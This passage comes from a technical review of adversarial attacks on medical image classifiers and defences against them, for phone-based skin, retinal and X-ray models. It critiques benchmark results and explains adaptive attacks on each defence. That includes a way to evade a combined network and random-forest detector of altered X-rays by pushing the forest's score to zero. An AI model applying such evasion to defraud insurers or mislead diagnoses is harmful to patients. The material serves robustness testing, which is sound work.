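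A steep loss suggests vulnerability, but it doesn't measure how easily the diagnosis changes. Multiplying all of a network's scores by ten makes the loss much steeper around a misclassified image without moving the boundary between diagnoses. The medical networks trained for 300 rounds on two or a few classes, which could have produced very large scores. Ma and colleagues also never varied the size of the network. If excess size were the main cause, MobileNetV2 should usually be less vulnerable than larger networks, but the comparisons with DenseNet and Inception don't show this.

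The same study found that attacked medical images were unusually easy to detect. A simple classifier using ResNet-50's internal features separated them from unaltered images with an AUC above 0.98. None of the attacks was designed to avoid detection, so the result doesn't show that a detector would stop an attacker who knew about it.

### Data, pretraining or the diagnostic task

Konz and Mazurowski (2024), in *The Effect of Intrinsic Dataset Properties on Generalization*, made a much fairer comparison. They trained the same six networks (three ResNets and three VGGs) on seven radiology datasets and four everyday ones. Every task had two classes and between 500 and 1,750 training images, and every image was resized to 224×224. The networks trained on medical images were typically more vulnerable.

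Konz and Mazurowski connect this with a property that they call label sharpness. They take 1,000 images, half from each class, and compute

label sharpness = largest value of (difference in labels / distance between images)

The labels are 0 and 1, so this equals one divided by the distance between the two most similar images with different labels. It was about 0.00025 for the medical datasets and 0.0001 for the everyday ones, so the closest such pair was about 2.5 times closer in the medical data. A small tumour can change the correct label of a breast scan while leaving nearly all of the image the same.

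Any classifier that labels both images in such a pair correctly must change its prediction somewhere between them, so at least one image is no further from the decision boundary than half the distance between the two. This doesn't prove that tiny perturbations will fool the classifier, because half that distance can be far larger than the perturbation an attacker is allowed. But across the datasets, networks were less robust where label sharpness was higher.

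This is the best evidence that medical tasks are more vulnerable, but the choice of everyday images may have widened the gap. Three of the four everyday datasets consist of tiny pictures enlarged to 224×224, so they contain little fine detail. The study also paired classes at random, and such pairs would usually be easier to tell apart than two breeds of dog. A comparison with pairs of similar breeds or bird species would show whether medical images are unusually vulnerable or whether any fine distinction is easy to attack. The study did not test compact networks or photographs of skin or retinas.

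Brittle but predictive patterns are another possible cause. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) argues that medical images are full of them. Ilyas and colleagues found such patterns in everyday images too, so their presence alone can't explain a difference in vulnerability between medical and everyday images.

Pretraining can explain part of the danger from attackers who lack access to the network. In the retinal tests described earlier, perturbations transferred far better when both networks had started from ImageNet weights. There is much less evidence that pretraining makes a white-box attack easier. Bortsova and colleagues cite an experiment on everyday images in which ordinary ImageNet pretraining did not improve white-box robustness in networks that later had adversarial training, but that is little evidence about ordinary fine-tuning.

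Results also vary widely between medical studies. Ma and colleagues found that skin images were the hardest to attack with FGSM, and ResNet-50 kept 30% accuracy on them at a budget of 1/255. In tests by Rodriguez and colleagues, ResNet-50's accuracy on skin images fell from 95% to 49% at a tenth of that budget, and its accuracy on chest X-rays was 9% at the full budget. The two groups used different skin datasets, and only Ma's group started from ImageNet weights. Either difference could affect the results, and "medical image" is too broad a category to predict how vulnerable a classifier will be.

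There is moderate evidence that networks trained on small radiology datasets are easier to attack than networks trained on datasets of everyday images of the same size. There is only weak evidence that this is because the images are medical, and similarity between the classes is a more plausible cause. A tester should therefore be cautious about reusing an ε that was found safe in an ImageNet study or on a different medical task.

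## Testing a model that has been defended

A developer whose classifier fails these attacks will probably add a defence. The tester then has to design new attacks with that defence in mind, because many defences stop only attackers who don't know about them. Adversarial training has the best record, and both defences that Athalye's group found free of gradient masking used it.

### Adversarial training

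Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, write adversarial training as a minimum-maximum problem:

minimum over θ of the average of [maximum over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y)], with no entry of δ larger than ε

Here θ stands for the network's weights. The inner step, usually PGD, searches for the perturbation δ within the budget that raises the loss most. The outer step then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed image. The two steps alternate for every batch because each weight update changes which perturbations work.

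With 10-step PGD, each weight update takes 11 gradient computations instead of one. For 2,637 training images and 50 passes through the data, that is about 1.45 million gradient computations per network instead of 132,000. This is practical for a small medical dataset but computationally demanding for ImageNet. Awad and colleagues therefore used free adversarial training, which needs less computation because it gets the gradients for the image and the weights from the same backward pass. It repeats each batch several times (four in their case) so that the perturbation can build up.

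The finished network has the same layers and number of weights as before, so the phone takes the same time to process each image.

Defending a model usually lowers its accuracy on unaltered images, which affects every patient, whether or not anyone attacks the device. *RobustART* (Tang, Gong and colleagues, 2021) reports that adversarial training cut ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy from 76.3% to 57.8%, and that of a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, from 66.6% to 60.1%.

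### Learning from a robust teacher

Robust distillation trains a compact network, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher, that has already had adversarial training. An ordinary label for a benign lesion contains only that diagnosis. A teacher might give the same lesion a 70% probability of being benign, 20% of being melanoma and 10% of being something else, so the student can also learn which diagnoses are easy to confuse.

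Zi, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Adversarial Robustness Distillation*, removed the true labels from the student's training altogether. Their student minimizes

(1 − α) × KL(S(x), T(x)) + α × KL(S(x′), T(x))

S and T are the student's and teacher's predicted probabilities. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, and α sets the balance between ordinary and altered images. The altered image x′ is the image within the budget for which the student's probabilities differ most from the teacher's probabilities for the original. The teacher is needed only during training, so the phone runs only the student.

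Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Collaboratively Guided Adversarial Robust Distillation with Teacher-Favorable Examples*, add a second altered image, on which the teacher is at least as confident of the correct class as it was on the original. The student learns from the teacher's answers to both images. Both groups tested their students on CIFAR-10 using AutoAttack with a budget of 8 grey levels:

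| Study and network | Undefended | Adversarial training | Distillation | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zi and colleagues, MobileNetV2 | 0.0% | 46.32% | 50.17% | 53.08% |
| Zi and colleagues, ResNet-18 | 0.0% | 45.83% | 51.49% | 53.08% |
| Li and colleagues, MobileNetV2 | 0.00% | 45.11% | 50.86% | 54.33% |
| Li and colleagues, ResNet-18 | 0.00% | 48.04% | 52.46% | 54.33% |

Distillation improved on adversarial training by about four to six percentage points. It also reduced MobileNetV2's clean accuracy slightly less. In Li and colleagues' tests, clean accuracy fell from 91.82% to 79.99% after adversarial training and to 82.19% after distillation. A two-class medical model may gain less from distillation, because the teacher's output is then a single probability.

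A distilled student's robustness depends partly on its teacher. *Adversarially Robust Distillation* (2019) found that an undefended teacher produces an undefended student, while a robust one can pass on most of its robustness even if the student is trained only on unaltered images. However, *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (2025) studies highly robust teachers that pass on little of their robustness through existing distillation methods. The tester should therefore attack the student itself and ignore the teacher's score.

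### The dermatoscopy benchmark

The main medical evidence, however, suggests that MobileNetV2 is hard to defend. Neethunath and colleagues gave five networks adversarial training on dermatoscopic images, which are magnified photographs of skin lesions, then attacked the networks with a budget of 4 grey levels. Under attack, MobileNetV2 was 0.15% accurate, while ConvNeXt, a larger convolutional network with design ideas from transformers, was 73.79% accurate. They conclude that networks designed for phones are exceptionally difficult to defend.

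The test set had 660 images. If 300 were malignant, as an even 80/20 split of the dataset implies, then the published accuracy and F1 score (which combines sensitivity with the share of positive results that are correct) determine how many malignant lesions each network found. This assumption reproduces all ten published F1 scores for unaltered images, so it is almost certainly right. The last three columns give the defended networks' accuracy under attack:

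| Network | Clean accuracy, before → after defence | Malignant lesions found, of 300 | FGSM | PGD | APGD-CE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 88.94 → 60.15% | 269 → 74 | 82.73% | 66.21% | 27.88% |
| DenseNet121 | 89.55 → 70.15% | 260 → 112 | 85.61% | 64.70% | 46.97% |
| MobileNetV2 | 85.15 → 70.15% | 245 → 109 | 66.36% | 19.85% | 0.15% |
| EfficientNet-B2 | 88.03 → 46.52% | 265 → 250 | 80.76% | 46.06% | 7.42% |
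| ConvNeXt | 87.73 → 82.27% | 279 → 262 | 81.21% | 78.64% | 73.79% |

Four of the five defended networks were useless for screening even without an attack. MobileNetV2 missed 191 of 300 malignant lesions. EfficientNet-B2 found most of them, but only because it also called 303 of the 360 benign lesions malignant. Attacking such a network reveals little about how well its architecture can be defended, because the training had already failed.

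Three networks also scored higher under FGSM than on unaltered images. ResNet50 rose from 60.15% to 82.73%, and even under PGD it scored 66.21%. Robust accuracy, as defined earlier, can't exceed clean accuracy, so some images that were misclassified before the attack must not have been counted as failures in the table.

One possible cause is batch normalization, which in a finished network relies on averages stored during training. If the training batches contained only adversarial images, the stored averages describe those images and may not suit unaltered ones. All four networks that lost 15 points or more of clean accuracy use batch normalization. ConvNeXt, which lost 5.5, uses a different method that stores no averages. MobileNetV2's results also fit this explanation. Its clean AUC was still 0.889, so it ranked lesions fairly well but applied the wrong threshold. Recomputing the averages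 on unaltered training images and repeating the test would check this explanation. Another possibility is that the networks learned to recognize traces of the attack, which depend on the true label because the attack uses it.

The attack settings raise further doubts. Neethunath and colleagues trained the networks on changes of up to 2 grey levels but tested them with changes of up to 4. They ran only APGD-CE and Square from AutoAttack, and the main results may not include Square, because their column is labelled "Auto-CE". The undefended ConvNeXt kept 12.73% accuracy under this attack, while the other undefended networks fell to 0.30% or less. The attack may simply have worked less well on ConvNeXt, and running APGD with the margin loss would be a good check.

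They also trained each network only once, so a bad training run could explain the gap between MobileNetV2 and ConvNeXt. The gap is too large to come from the choice of test images. MobileNetV2's 0.15% is a single surviving image, with a 95% interval of 0.03–0.85%, while ConvNeXt's interval is 70.3–77.0%.

ConvNeXt's result is the most believable in the table, since its accuracy falls steadily as the attacks get stronger. On these figures, though, the defended ConvNeXt gives more correct diagnoses overall than the undefended one only if attackers alter more than about 8% of the images. That rate may be plausible for insurance claims but is very unlikely in routine screening.

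### Whether MobileNetV2 is unusually hard to defend

The CIFAR-10 results suggest that MobileNetV2 can be defended. In Zi and colleagues' test, it did slightly better than ResNet-18 after ordinary adversarial training. *What Do Adversarially trained Neural Networks Focus* (2022) compared MobileNetV2 with a much larger network, Wide ResNet-34-10, and found practically the same accuracy under 20-step PGD, 44.42% against 44.45%.

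Awad and colleagues' ImageNet experiment is a closer match to the dermatoscopy benchmark, because they also trained with a budget of 2 grey levels and their tests included 4. These are the results for the four architectures that appear in both studies:

| Network after adversarial training | Clean | PGD, 2 grey levels | PGD, 4 grey levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 58.52% | 29.97% | 11.67% |
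| ResNet50 | 60.59% | 31.49% | 13.21% |
| DenseNet121 | 63.51% | 33.33% | 13.30% |
| EfficientNet-B2 | 66.56% | 37.02% | 14.91% |

MobileNetV2 comes last, but it trails ResNet50 by only 1.5 points at either budget, with about one-seventh as many weights. Doubling the budget more than halved every network's remaining accuracy, so the mismatch between training and testing probably lowered the dermatoscopy results too. Awad and colleagues used 20-step PGD, and AutoAttack would presumably give lower figures for all four networks.

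Two results count against Neethunath and colleagues' suggestion that depthwise separable convolutions make compact networks fragile. ConvNeXt, their most robust network, also filters each channel separately and mixes the channels with 1×1 layers. EfficientNet-B2 does the same, and it was the most robust of the four networks on ImageNet.

None of this shows that MobileNetV2 would do well on skin lesions. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, while the dermatoscopy study had 2,637, and a small network may need more careful training when data are scarce. Tang and colleagues found that changing only the optimizer, the rule that updates the weights, raised an undefended MobileNetV3's accuracy under PGD from 11.4% to 21.6%. A fair medical test would tune each network's training separately, repeat it with several seeds, and use the same ε for training and testing. It could also try the defended ConvNeXt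 as a teacher for MobileNetV2.

### Defences that faced only weak attacks

Yenumala, Zhang and Lo, in *Towards More Robust and Scalable Deep Learning Systems for Medical Image Analysis*, report much better results for compact networks. They fine-tuned DenseNet121, MobileNetV2 and ResNet50 on 28×28-pixel versions of four medical image datasets, enlarged to 32×32. They defended the networks with adversarial training and tested them with FGSM at ε = 0.001 to 0.005, which is 0.26 to 1.3 grey levels. Three of the five budgets are too small to change a stored 8-bit image.

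On breast ultrasound, the defended MobileNetV2 scored 71.79% on unaltered images and 74.36% under the strongest attack. About 73% of the training images were normal or benign, so a network that always answered "normal or benign" would score about the same, with or without an attack. On skin lesions, the defended model scored between 65.5% and 67.1% at every attack strength, and about 67% of the images in the source collection show ordinary moles. Yenumala and colleagues report only accuracy, so readers can't tell whether the defence made the network robust or made it give the most common answer regardless of the image.

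Yenumala and colleagues tried distillation only with DenseNet121 as the teacher and a small custom network as the student, so the study contains no distilled MobileNetV2. On retinal scans the student kept 77.13% accuracy at the largest budget, while its teacher fell to 34.40%. The teacher had no defence, and *Adversarially Robust Distillation* found that such teachers don't produce robust students. The student may have kept its accuracy because the attack couldn't use its gradients. It is also unclear whether the adversarial images were recomputed for the defended networks or reused from the originals. Running PGD on the student, followed by a query attack, would probably show whether it is robust. The study doesn't show how any of these defences would perform against multi-step attacks, or against perturbations of 2 grey levels or more.

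Changing the architecture can look like a defence for similar reasons. Wasserman (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Medical Classification via Attentive Convolutional Neural Networks*, added an attention block, which gives more weight to selected regions of the image, to two large networks. The block helped ResNet-50 on skin and retinal images. But on chest X-rays, ResNet-50 had 80.5% accuracy under PGD at ε = 0.32 with or without the block. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this ε lets the attack change each pixel by up to 82 grey levels, enough to erase most findings. Either the attack failed or both versions of the network were giving nearly every image the same label.

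### Attacks on the whole defended system

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, got around 13 published defences whose developers had already tried to adapt their attacks. They recommend attacking the complete system, with as simple a loss as possible. How the tester does this depends on the defence, and so does the time the defence takes on a phone. These times assume a phone that needs 103 milliseconds for each pass through the network:

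| Defence | Passes per image | Time per image | Change to the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 1 | 0.10 s | None, but use several losses |
| Preprocessing | 1 | 0.10 s | Include the preprocessing in every step |
| Comparing outputs before and after preprocessing | 2 | 0.21 s | Fool the classifier and keep the two outputs close |
| Randomized smoothing | 100 | 10.3 s | Average the gradient over many noisy copies |

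Preprocessing takes almost no time. Mukta and colleagues measured 0.02 to 0.74 milliseconds for theirs. The tester attacks a model defended this way by treating the preprocessing filter as the network's first layer. Gradients pass through a blur normally, while JPEG compression and reduced bit depth need the straight-through gradient used for INT8 networks.

Reducing the bit depth shows why an attacker who knows about the defence has an advantage. A four-bit filter rounds each pixel value to one of 16 levels, spaced 17 apart. A value of 24 rounds down to 17, but 26 rounds up to 34, so the filter turns a change of 2 into a change of 17. An attacker who can change each pixel by at most 2 can do this to 4 out of every 17 possible values. An attacker who ignores the filter also changes pixels where rounding removes the change.

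Some defences instead rebuild the image to remove any perturbation, often with a random component. *Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation* (2025) tests one with 200 PGD steps, averaging the gradient over 20 random draws at each step. That is 4,000 gradient computations per image, or 2 million for 500 images. *One Stone, Two Birds* (2025) runs both this kind of attack and AutoAttack on its own defence. It uses AutoAttack for the adversarially trained networks in its comparison because they were trained on PGD examples, so testing them with PGD overstates their robustness.

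Transfer tests need adapting too. Awad and colleagues computed perturbations of up to 16 grey levels on small surrogate networks and tested them on larger target networks. Defended targets averaged 48.09% accuracy when the surrogates were undefended, but only 13.16% when the surrogates were also adversarially trained. A tester who attacks a defended app through an undefended surrogate will therefore probably overestimate its robustness.

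### Detectors

Chahid, Chahid and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Statistical Invariants to Fortify CNN-Based Medical Diagnostics Against Adversarial Perturbations*, built a detector for altered X-rays from two parts. A small convolutional network examines the picture. A random forest, which combines the votes of 200 decision trees, examines summary statistics such as the spread of brightness values and the amount of fine detail. The detector flags an image if

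0.4 × network's probability + 0.6 × forest's probability ≥ 0.5

With a budget of 0.006, or about 1.5 grey levels, its AUC was 0.919, compared with 0.901 for the network alone. Chahid and colleagues also report that it beat adversarial training, which had an AUC of 0.700. That comparison is hard to interpret because adversarial training is meant to correct the diagnosis, not to recognize altered images.

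They tested mainly with PGD attacks that weren't designed to evade the combined detector, and they acknowledge that an informed attack is possible. Such an attack could start from the detector's formula. If an attacker pushes the network's probability to zero, the forest has to be at least 83% sure before the detector flags an image. If the attacker instead pushes the forest's probability to zero, the detector can never flag the image, because the network contributes at most 0.4, which is below the threshold.

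A random forest detector has no gradient, but many of the statistics it uses are smooth functions of the pixels. The tester can add a penalty to the PGD loss that keeps those statistics close to their original values, then finish with a query attack on the whole system. An image counts as a success only if the diagnosis is wrong and the detector does not flag it.

False alarms matter as much as missed attacks. A detector that wrongly flags 5% of normal images produces 500 false alarms for every 10,000 normal images. If attacks are rare, nearly every alarm will be false, and staff will soon learn to ignore the alarms.

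### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing adds fresh random noise to many copies of the image, classifies each copy and reports the most common answer. Developers normally train the network on noisy images first so that it can cope. Unlike the other defences here, smoothing comes with a mathematical guarantee. If the winning diagnosis gets a share p of the votes, no perturbation smaller than

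radius = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the result. The radius is an ℓ2 distance, σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard normal curve with a share p of the area to its left. This p is the share over infinitely many copies, which the tester has to estimate from a limited number.

With 100 copies, the calculation takes 10.3 seconds on the phone in the example. Even if all 100 agree, the tester can be 95% confident only that p is at least 97.0%, because 0.97¹⁰⁰ is about 5%. Noise with σ = 0.25 (64 grey levels) then gives a radius of σΦ⁻¹(0.97), which is about 0.25 × 1.88 = 0.47.

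That guarantee is too small to help against an attacker who can change every pixel. For a 224×224 colour image, an ℓ2 radius of 0.47 covers an ℓ∞ budget of only 0.31 grey levels. Covering 2 grey levels takes a radius of 3.04, which would need noise with a standard deviation of about 410 grey levels, enough to hide any lesion. More copies help only a little, and the 100,000 used in some research papers would take this phone almost three hours per image.

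A smoothed model may still resist attacks beyond the guaranteed radius, and the tester can measure this using PGD with the gradient averaged over many noisy copies of the image. The report should give both the guaranteed accuracy and the accuracy under attack, since they are lower and upper bounds on robust accuracy. Smoothing will usually be too slow for a compact network on a phone.

### Signed images and human review

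Some safeguards don't involve the model. A camera can compute a hash of each image file and sign it with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that no pixel has changed. This works equally well against every attack on the stored file, whatever its ε, and doesn't affect accuracy. Hiding a watermark in the pixels is riskier, since watermarks alone lowered MobileNetV2's accuracy on chest X-rays in the test described earlier.

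Neethunath and colleagues note that signatures and watermarks require control over how images are created and distributed, and can't authenticate images that already exist. Ordinary cropping or recompression also breaks a signature, so the app has to sign the exact file that the classifier will receive. In the insurance example, a signature made at capture would stop the dermatologist from perturbing a saved photograph, but not from putting a patch on the lens or photographing a different mole or a perturbed image on a screen. The signing key also has to be stored in protected hardware, because the dermatologist owns the phone.

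Human review can catch what signatures miss if the reviewer diagnoses the image afresh instead of looking for signs of tampering. The pathologist in the breast tissue study read perturbed patches as accurately as the originals, whereas radiologists asked to spot altered mammograms often failed.

It also matters which images people review. In the earlier screening example, the attacked app flagged 100 images and cleared 900, and 45 of those it cleared showed disease. Reviewing every flagged image would find none of these 45 cases, but reviewing a random tenth of the cleared images would find four or five.

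Random checks work much better against fraud, because the fraudster has to avoid detection repeatedly. If an insurer has a second dermatologist examine a random 10% of claims, someone who submits 50 perturbed photographs in separate claims has only a 0.5% chance that none is checked. The reviewer may still accept a borderline mole, so the insurer should look for patterns across each clinician's claims as well as examining each picture.
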